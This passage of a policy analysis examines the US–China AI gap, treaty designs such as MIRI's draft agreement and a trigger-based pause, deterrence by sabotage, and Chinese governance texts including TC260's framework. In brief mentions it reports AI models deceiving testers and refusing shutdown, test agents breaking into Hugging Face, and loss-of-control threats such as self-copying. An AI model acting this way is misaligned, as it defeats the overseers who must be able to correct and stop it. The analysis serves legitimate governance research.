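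The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro seemed only about two months behind. CAISI found a lag of eight months using tests it had chosen in advance, some of which are not public and so are harder for a developer to train for. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, likewise estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The longer estimates therefore probably deserve more weight.

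Some widely quoted figures make the gap look much smaller. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%". Heffernan (2026), in the investor newsletter *United States vs China*, traces that number to Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and gives ratings of 1,503 for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one. On a standard rating scale, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. Expressing that lead as a percentage of the rating has no clear meaning, and people judging everyday answers may not notice differences that matter for biology or hacking.

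Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, beat the leading American models in Arena's tests of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had "reset the AI race overnight". A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading American models in cyber capabilities. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It never gained full control of a target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. However, K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A treaty's members would therefore have reason to worry about a non-party's models long before those models were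 the best in the world.

By late November the gap may have been widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models lagged by up to nine months because their developers had lost access to some rented chips and American companies had made their models harder to copy. It quoted index scores of 65 for the leading American model and 47 for the leading Chinese one, though part of the difference comes from a recent change in the index's method. Overall, the 2026 evidence suggests that the best Chinese models were roughly four to nine months behind.

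### Each country's share of computing power

The gap in compute is wider and harder to measure. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. A chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), which credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, gives the United States about 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%, a ratio of about five to one. The 80,000 Hours article describes its figure as compute for training models, whereas MUFG's chart seems to cover AI compute more generally, which may explain some of the difference.

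A third estimate, from the statistics website *US vs China*, falls in between. It lists 850,000 "H100-equivalents" in the United States and 110,000 in China, based on Epoch AI's data of March 2025. This unit counts each chip by its peak speed relative to that of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. But the data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity.

All such figures are hard to interpret because Chinese companies rent many chips in other countries, and a count of chips in China would miss them. According to 80,000 Hours, ByteDance runs a cluster of advanced Nvidia chips in Norway, and most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore.

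Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours would expect China's models to be about 13 months behind if compute alone determined results, but they trail by only about six and a half. Much of the difference may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap. Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese developers deny having relied on it.

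### Barrett's model of self-enforcing agreements

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked which treaties can survive when no higher authority can make states comply. He considered a treaty stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He was writing about pollution, where each country pays for its own cuts and every country shares the benefit. Restraint in AI has a similar structure if the danger is an accident or a weapon whose harm would cross borders.

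In Barrett's model, if so many states leave a treaty that restraint no longer benefits the remaining members, they give it up too. A state has good reason to stay if its departure would cause that collapse, but good reason to leave if its departure would change nothing. Barrett concluded that a treaty can keep many members when it achieves little more than they would have achieved separately, but that few will stay when cooperation would achieve a great deal.

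In an invented case with the United States, China and five smaller states, the United States gives up 8 units of benefit by exercising restraint. American restraint is worth 5 units to every state, including the United States, because it makes a disaster less likely. Chinese restraint is also worth 5 units to every state, and restraint by each smaller state is worth 0.5.

| States that hold back | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net |
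|---|---|---|---|
| US alone | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| US and the five smaller states | 7.5 | 8 | −0.5 |
| US and China | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 8 | +4.5 |

Without China, the United States would gain 7.5 and lose 8 by holding back, so it would not do so. With China and the others, it would gain 12.5 and lose 8, a net gain of 4.5. Economists would call China's participation pivotal because it decides whether there is a treaty at all. If China would also lose 8 by holding back, it is in the same position. It might like to leave and still benefit from American restraint, but each country stays in because it expects the other to leave if it does, which would end its own net gain of 4.5.

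The smaller states face no such threat. If restraint sets each of them back 0.8, a small state that leaves avoids that loss and gives up only the 0.5 it gained from its own restraint. The United States still gains 12, well above the 8 it gives up, so it stays in the treaty, and the small state gets most of the benefit without restraining itself. If all five small states leave, the two large powers each still come out 2 ahead, so the stable treaty in this example has only two members.

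The result changes if China accounts for less of the danger. Suppose Chinese restraint is worth 2 and restraint by each of the five others is worth 1.1, so the total is still 12.5. The United States then gains 10.5 without China and would go ahead. China could free-ride. Some of the smaller states would become pivotal, because the United States needs at least three of them to cover its cost.

In the original example, the treaty without China fails by only half a unit. The five smaller states gain far more from it than they give up, so together they could make up the American shortfall. But two features of AI would make China matter more than it does in this example. First, if China kept building while the United States paused, it might gain a military or commercial lead, whereas a country that stays outside a pollution treaty does not usually become more powerful by polluting. If China's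 lead reduced the American payoff by another 3, the shortfall would be 3.5. Second, it may be wrong to add up the benefits of each country's restraint. If a single runaway system anywhere could cause a global catastrophe, restraint by everyone except China might be worth much less than 7.5.

### Whether restraint is pointless while China races

American opponents of a slowdown often say that it would be pointless because China would not slow down. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, the former White House official responsible for AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Amodei has made a more careful version of the argument. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects would move ahead if they slowed any further.

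American restraint would achieve something even if China stayed outside a treaty. American models can cause accidents, as when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and holding those models back would reduce that risk. In the worked example, restraint without China is worth 7.5 to the United States, which refuses because it would have to give up 8.

Amodei's version also implies that American developers could slow down somewhat without falling behind. With a six-month lead, they could stop for about six months, or work at half speed for about a year, before Chinese developers caught up, if Chinese progress continued at the same rate. But Chinese progress might slow too, because developers who learn from American models would have less to copy once those models stopped improving, though they could still copy existing ones. Nobody seems to have measured how much a pause in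 one country would slow the other.

Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and no one had a clear answer. Their implicit answer was "the larger, the better", which would mean never slowing down. Qian thinks people fear China partly because of advantages that would matter little during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

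These replies work best for a short or partial slowdown. A treaty that stopped frontier training for ten years would give China time to close any lead it has faced so far, so the treaty's members would need some way to bring China in or hold it back. In the autumn of 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government was offering to slow down first. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) observed that neither seemed willing to slow down, even though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed some kind of slowdown.

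### Making the treaty wait for named states

Negotiators can protect the first members by having the treaty take effect only after certain states have joined. If those states included both the United States and China, either could sign without the risk of having to pause while the other stayed outside.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. The negotiators chose states that had taken part in the final talks and had nuclear reactors. More than 170 states have ratified, but the treaty is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature, because nine of the 44 have never ratified or have withdrawn their ratification. China and the United States both signed in 1996 but never ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

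The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been of some use even though it has not entered into force. By 2025, North Korea was the only state that had openly tested a nuclear weapon this century, and the organisation preparing for the treaty runs a worldwide network of stations that can detect nuclear explosions. But the treaty cannot take effect until every state on a list has ratified it, which gives each of those states a veto. An AI treaty with such a list should keep it very short, perhaps only the United States and China, and could let its members start reporting and testing while they wait for the listed states to ratify.

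A treaty can set a threshold for taking effect based on its members' combined share of some total, without naming the countries that must join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. If an AI treaty required its members to hold two-thirds of the world's AI compute between them, then on MUFG's figures it could take effect without China but not without the United States. That threshold would suit countries that had decided they could manage without China, but it would not reassure countries that thought they needed China to join.

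### Drawing China in with trade measures and money

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for a treaty that started without China and later got it to join. Its parties agreed to stop trading the controlled chemicals with non-parties and to restrict imports of products containing them. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer places to buy from or sell to. Barrett later identified these trade measures as a main reason for the protocol's success, because they penalized countries for staying outside, which would otherwise have let them free-ride.

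The threat alone did not persuade China, which wanted help paying to replace the chemicals. In London in 1990, the parties set up a fund for developing countries, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also had ten more years to comply.

But conditions were unusually favourable. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and the US government had estimated that the benefits to the United States of cutting the chemicals would exceed the costs even if it acted alone. In terms of the worked example, this meant that no country was pivotal.

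Trade measures would be harder to apply to AI. Customs officers can stop a refrigerator, but a company can download a Chinese model for free and run it domestically. Many already do, and some would suffer if they had to stop. El Financiero reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models hosted on local servers. Polsia, a start-up in San Francisco, cut its spending on AI from $1 million a month to $100,000 by switching mainly to a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Treaty members could more easily block paid Chinese AI services, but companies could still download the free models.

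The offer to China would also have to change, since China is no longer a poor country that needs help to comply. It might value access to chips and members' markets, or a share in running the treaty, more than money from a fund.

### Controlling the supply of chips

A few countries supply most of what anyone needs to train a frontier model. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that the world's best chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the most advanced chip-making machines. South Korea makes much of the fast memory that AI chips require. A treaty that included the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could therefore limit what non-parties build. The members would also have jurisdiction over the owners of most existing chips. Epoch AI estimates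 that five American companies owned 71% of the AI compute it tracked at the end of 2025.

Some evidence suggests that enforcement works. According to 80,000 Hours, Malaysia began requiring export permits after the United States threatened to restrict shipments there, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. Zhipu (now called Z.ai) reportedly postponed releases in late 2026 because it had less access to advanced chips. Anthropic calls American controls "incredibly successful" and wants them tightened, though it competes with the Chinese companies they hold back.

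But chip controls can only delay a determined non-party. China already has many chips, it makes some of its own, and in 2026 its companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just under the limits in the export rules. A lower cap on training is also harder to enforce. The draft agreement discussed below sets the cap at 10²⁴ operations, which a thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could perform in about a month. A chip coalition may keep a non-party from training the world's largest model, but it can't enforce a cap that low.

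The members could also offer to supply China with chips if it joined, but the offer may have limited appeal. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, Beijing told its companies to hold off on buying it, to protect China's own chip industry. Years of being denied chips may also have convinced Chinese leaders never again to depend on a supply that rivals can cut off.

### A treaty that starts when the danger appears

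States might agree now to limits that take effect only once AI reaches a defined level of danger. The trigger could be a test result, such as one showing that a model can copy itself onto other computers and evade attempts to shut it down. Governments that doubt the danger could sign more readily, since they would expect the limits never to take effect. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a related design, in which models above a compute threshold need outside audits and a network of AI safety institutes can pause development if the risk is unacceptable.

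If China stayed outside such a treaty, American developers would probably reach the trigger first. Based on the 2026 figures, the members would have perhaps four to nine months before a Chinese model reached the same level. They could use that time to show Beijing the test results, which would be better evidence than anyone has today, and ask it to stop as well. Distillation or theft of the American model would shorten this period, so the members would need to lock the model away at once.

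The trigger might come too late. A developer might not notice that its model has crossed the threshold, or might hide it, and governments might argue over the result for months. Members would also know little about how far a non-party's developers had got. Even so, this design requires the least from governments that don't yet accept the danger, and it gives China a natural moment to join.

### MIRI's draft agreement

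In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, drafted a treaty that would put the United States and China at the head of a coalition. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require supervision of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone who owns connected chips equivalent to more than about 16 H100s would have to keep them in facilities that the coalition monitors. Governments would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

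Like the United States, China would have to stop its frontier training, declare its chips and let outsiders check how its companies use them. These would be drastic changes in both countries. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly six times the proposed cap.

Other states could join on similar terms. The members would deny chips and chip-making equipment to states that refused, and would watch them for signs of dangerous projects. If one of these states still moved towards superintelligence, the members could impose sanctions first and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or use armed force.

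Such measures might be enough to deter a small country with one large data centre. Using them against China would mean threatening a nuclear-armed state with the world's second-largest AI industry. MIRI had good reason to choose a US–China coalition, since without China its plan would depend on a threat that members might not dare to carry out. MIRI also admits that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

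### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed relying on threats instead of a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that no great power would let a rival build a system that could give it lasting dominance or escape its control. The threatened state could spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training, openly attack its computers or power supply, and eventually bomb the data centre. If both sides know this, in their view, neither will recklessly try to build such a system.

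*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already roughly describes relations between the great powers. It doesn't require China to sign anything. The paper also recommends keeping chips and dangerous models from terrorists and investing in American chip-making.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, criticised the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage would have to happen before any attack, based on intelligence about what a rival's computers might soon produce. A government that overestimated its rival's progress could start a war over an ordinary training run, and one that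 underestimated it would act too late.

Sabotage also might not achieve much. A developer can keep copies of a model in many places and resume training elsewhere. Chinese companies also rent clusters abroad, so an attack on one could mean an attack on Malaysia or Norway. Once a company has published a model's weights, sabotage cannot stop others from using their copies.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has always coped with uncertain thresholds, and that governments can clarify theirs by talking to each other. That is reasonable, but it makes deterrence more like an agreement. Washington would still have to tell Beijing which projects it would attack, and would need some way to find out, before attacking, whether a suspicious training run was harmless.

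## What the Chinese government has published on AI governance

Chinese officials have published a good deal about what China has asked for and promised on AI governance. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements from 2017 onward. However, MIRI wants a treaty and chose statements that suggest China would cooperate.

These texts differ in authority. A speech by Xi isn't law, but ministries and standards bodies revise their documents to match it. A position paper from the foreign ministry shows what Chinese diplomats will argue at the UN. The State Council Information Office publishes white papers for the central government to explain policy. Guidance from a technical committee describes what regulators would like companies to do. Of the documents below, only the agreement that founded WAICO binds China under international law.

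China has no general law on AI, though it has narrower binding rules, for example on chatbots that serve the public. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for a general law in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer, according to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore. The legislature then added a provision on AI to an existing cyber law, but the newsletter found no new duties for developers in it. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in Prothom Alo.

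### Military AI since 2021

In December 2021 the Chinese government submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN conference in Geneva on conventional weapons. The government asked all countries, especially major powers, to develop military AI cautiously and not to seek absolute military advantage. It also called for weapon systems to stay under human control, with people able to halt them at any time. The paper does not define human control or provide a way to check whether an army maintains it.

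Other Chinese submissions suggest that Beijing would accept only a narrow ban. In 2018 Chinese diplomats said they would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A 2022 Chinese working paper described unacceptable weapons as ones that are lethal, work without human intervention throughout their task, can't be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, adding an off switch would be enough to exempt it. Few armies would want a weapon they could never stop, so such a ban would barely restrict them.

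China has accepted some international texts on military AI but not others. Several of these texts came from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023.

| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed it | Endorsed it |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Stayed out | Wrote it |
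| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Abstained | Voted for it |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Declined | Endorsed it |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, Lima, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed |
| REAIM pledge, Spain, February 2026 | Declined | Declined |

None of these texts is legally binding. The US government announced the Political Declaration at the Hague summit and published the final version that November. More than 50 governments have endorsed the declaration, which calls for senior officials to oversee the most consequential uses of military AI and for governments to keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. An earlier draft also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the US government removed that passage.

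China's refusal to endorse the Seoul blueprint is hard to interpret. The blueprint called for human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, in Lima, Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China did not object to every written commitment on the subject. Xi may have found the Seoul wording too broad, since "informing" a decision could include analysing radar data. Or he may have preferred to make the promise directly to Washington instead of at a summit that American allies had organised.

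The State Council Information Office again addressed military AI in a white paper on arms control published on 27 November 2025. According to AI Safety in China, the paper repeats the call for human control over weapons and China's commitment to avoid an AI arms race, and it calls for quality controls and procedures for responding to risks. It also warns about combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. Its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber matters do not mention risks from AI.

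In September 2026 Sun Lei, China's deputy representative at the UN, again urged governments to be cautious to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. The same month Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that AI was moving from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited the American and Israeli conflict with Iran. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises his essay. The Chinese government has a reason to keep its own promises general if it expects AI to matter this much in war.

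### The 2023 Initiative and the 2024 UN resolution

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, and the foreign ministry published its text. The Initiative sets out principles for all governments and has shaped most of what China has published on civilian AI since. It says that AI should always remain under human control and that governments should set up a system for testing and assessing AI according to its level of risk. It also calls on them to respect other countries' sovereignty, give developing countries a larger voice, and discuss creating an international institution for AI within the UN framework. On military AI, it repeats the 2021 appeal for caution.

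The Chinese government also used the Initiative to object to American policy without naming the United States. It opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, and it opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt supply chains. A year earlier, the United States had imposed broad export controls on advanced chips. The Initiative does not specify which models are too dangerous to release, who would test them, or what China would do differently.

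Chinese diplomats then took the least contentious part of this programme to the UN. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted without a vote their resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries get the skills, computers and data they need to use AI. More than 140 countries sponsored it, including the United States. China had earlier co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI.

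General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. The Chinese one covers only civilian AI and calls for training, technology sharing and international partnerships. It does not address AI that escapes control or limits on developers. That September the foreign minister, Wang Yi, followed it with a capacity-building plan for developing countries, which AI Safety in China reported from the UN Summit of the Future. The consensus on the resolution shows that nearly every government will support help for poorer countries, but it gives little indication of whether China would accept restrictions.

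### The Action Plan of July 2025

China released a longer text on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives all 13 of its points. Most concern economic development, with passages on clean power for data centres, AI in farming and medicine, high-quality data, and public services that adopt AI early.

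Point 10 deals with safety. It contains proposals for:

- a system for testing and assessing AI risks, with different rules for different levels of risk;
- the sharing of information about threats;
- mechanisms for responding to emergencies;
- AI services whose outputs investigators can trace;
- more research on making AI interpretable and safe.

Several of these resemble what Washington and Beijing discussed in 2026, especially the sharing of threat information. Under capacity-building, China makes another useful suggestion, for platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. Governments would first have to agree on what counts as an adequate test, which they have not done.

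The Action Plan repeatedly uses words such as "controllability", but it doesn't describe an AI system that resists its operators, and it has no passage on military AI. It also has no deadlines, budget or list of the officials who would carry it out. Nearly every point appeals to "all parties", so a reader can't use the plan to judge whether China has done its share.

Premier Li Qiang opened the conference by calling for AI to always remain under human control and describing it as an international public good, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that he also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. This proposal became WAICO.

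### WAICO

The Chinese government spent the next year recruiting members for WAICO. On 17 June 2026 the State Council Information Office presented a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance: China's Principles, Proposals and Actions*. It covers global governance as a whole, of which AI is only one part, and like other white papers it explains policy without creating legal duties. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), Xinhua reported at the time that China was stepping up preparations for WAICO and would welcome all parties.

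Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. "Independent" means that WAICO is not a UN agency, though UN secretary-general António Guterres attended the ceremony.

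| Region | Founding members | Later members |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | South Africa, Lesotho, Mozambique, Zambia, Kenya, Ethiopia, Congo (Brazzaville), Cameroon, Senegal, Algeria | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
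| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

This list comes from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

No member of the European Union has joined, and neither have the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India, Canada, Singapore, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. China is the only member whose companies build models near the frontier. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members make up nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population figure seems high, because the 37 countries have roughly 3.3 billion people, about 40% of the world total. More than two-fifths of those people live in China.

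A Council of members makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups. SESEC lists three priorities for the organisation: building capacity in developing countries, matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source AI.

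These descriptions of WAICO include the promotion of safe and trustworthy AI, but no power to test models, inspect developers or penalise a member. It therefore looks more like a development agency with a standards committee than a regulator. It could still affect safety indirectly if its members adopted common technical standards, because companies selling to them would have to meet those standards. Chinese experts would probably draft many of the standards. SESEC leaves open whether members will shape the rules or adopt Chinese ones.

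### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

The day after the signing, Xi opened the World AI Conference. AI Safety in China noted that he had never attended it before. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, Xi (2026) made four "observations", on innovation, safety, culture and governance, in that order.

On safety, Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end he added that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". According to DigiChina, this was his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. At a Politburo study session in January, he had raised the risk of losing control of future technologies in general.

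Xi didn't explain what losing control would look like. He might have meant AI that its operators can't stop or, more broadly, criminals misusing AI or AI changing society faster than the state can manage. Just before he mentioned human control, Xi referred to "abuses and malicious use", which fits the broader meaning. But he also distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks", which gives some support to the narrower meaning, because inherent risks lie in the technology itself. DigiChina's contributors thought he might be worried about AI that behaves unpredictably, but did not find it clear that Chinese leaders share the concerns of AI safety researchers.

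Immediately after the passage on human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", a common Chinese description of American export controls. By raising it there, he treated the controls as a safety issue and implied that withholding chips adds to the danger. He also spoke against placing one country's security above that of others.

In his first observation, Xi presented open source as a means to growth. He wanted countries to encourage it, along with collaboration and sharing, and mentioned no risk from it. But publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so it is hard to reconcile with a promise that AI will always stay under human control.

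Xi asked countries to "recognize the important role of the United Nations", which was milder than the Action Plan, where China called the UN the main channel. He may just have been brief. Two months later, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun again said that China supported the UN in the main role, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Xi also wanted a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", but he didn't say whether it should be binding.

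His most definite promises concerned aid. Over five years, China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in training and seminar programmes, set up AI application centres with six regional groups, and give 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system. Anyone can check in 2031 whether China has kept those promises. He made no comparable promises on safety. He did not mention armed forces or limits on frontier models, and he mentioned the United States only as the place where researchers first proposed the idea of AI in 1956.

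### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's most detailed text on dangerous AI is the AI Safety Governance Framework, published by a standards body, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator, and has published a new version of the framework each September since 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described version 2.0 as a comprehensive account of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand the risks of AI.

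| | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main emphasis | Risks within AI and from its use | Adds wider effects on jobs and ethics | Adds AI agents and robots as separate subjects |
| Loss of control | Future AI might gather resources, copy itself and seek power | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first | AI already shows signs of improving itself |
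| International work | Cooperation and sharing of good practice | Rules made through the UN, G20 and other bodies | Respect for sovereignty and a right not to take sides |

SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2025), an English text of the first version, includes technical measures for models, training data and computing facilities. TC260 also wrote in 2024 that it could not rule out AI developing self-awareness and competing with humans for control. In 2025 it made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle, and an expert commentary on the regulator's website linked this principle to human survival, according to Prothom Alo. Version 2.0 also introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists practical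 additions, such as a way to roll a model back to an earlier version during development.

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which gives guidance to companies, on 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi met Trump in Washington. The preface repeats several phrases almost word for word from Xi's speech two months earlier and refers to the four questions he had posed in Shanghai.

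The preface also goes further than Xi did. TC260 wrote that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models optimise themselves and recursively improve. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. The committee called for attention and vigilance over whether the pace and direction of this process will exceed human foresight and control. This is a change from 2024, when it treated loss of control as something that might happen one day. However, TC260 did not suggest slowing the trend. A few lines later it named promoting AI innovation as the "first priority", with preventing risks as the starting point and goal of governance.

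Version 3.0 discusses models that deceived their testers and refused commands to shut down, according to a Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. These are among the behaviours that most worry American safety researchers. TC260 also covers subjects that American lawmakers rarely discuss as AI safety, including threats to the state's ideology, AI that narrows what people read, and the loss of cultural diversity.

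The item OhmyNews found most striking lists supply interruptions caused by some countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI. Version 1.0 had a similar passage in 2024, but the item still matters because American officials regard chip controls as a safety measure, while the Chinese guidance lists them as a danger.

An appendix to version 3.0 covers AI agents. OhmyNews compares it to a personnel system. Each agent would have its own identity and only the access it needs, and a person would have to approve high-risk actions. A company retiring an agent would cancel its credentials and shut down any processes still running. These rules address a practical cause of lost control, since people can't easily stop an agent if they don't know what access it has.

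The framework is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of China University of Political Science and Law described it as a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Companies that want to stay on good terms with the regulator therefore have reason to follow it.

In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator and two other agencies issued a policy on AI agents that identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper actions, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

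### Testing bodies and CnAISDA

In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said that under version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, companies would assess their own systems, outside testers would verify the results, and regulators would carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the cyberspace regulator, admitted in the same report that China urgently needed more regular professional testing to detect poisoned training data and hidden weaknesses in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safeguards.

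China's closest counterpart to the British and American testing institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Leading Chinese institutions launched it around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to AI Safety in China (2025). It is a network of existing universities and research institutes and has no legal power over developers. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) called its emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI, but expected it to face substantial challenges at home. Those challenges probably remain, since Asia Society found in mid-2026 that no Chinese body had clear authority to evaluate frontier models. Foreign experts can discuss research with CnAISDA but can't assume it speaks for the regulator.

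In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published an assessment of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. In one set of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT itself says that Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks. CAICT gave loss of control "medium-low priority" because it judged the harm unlikely in the near term, though very severe.

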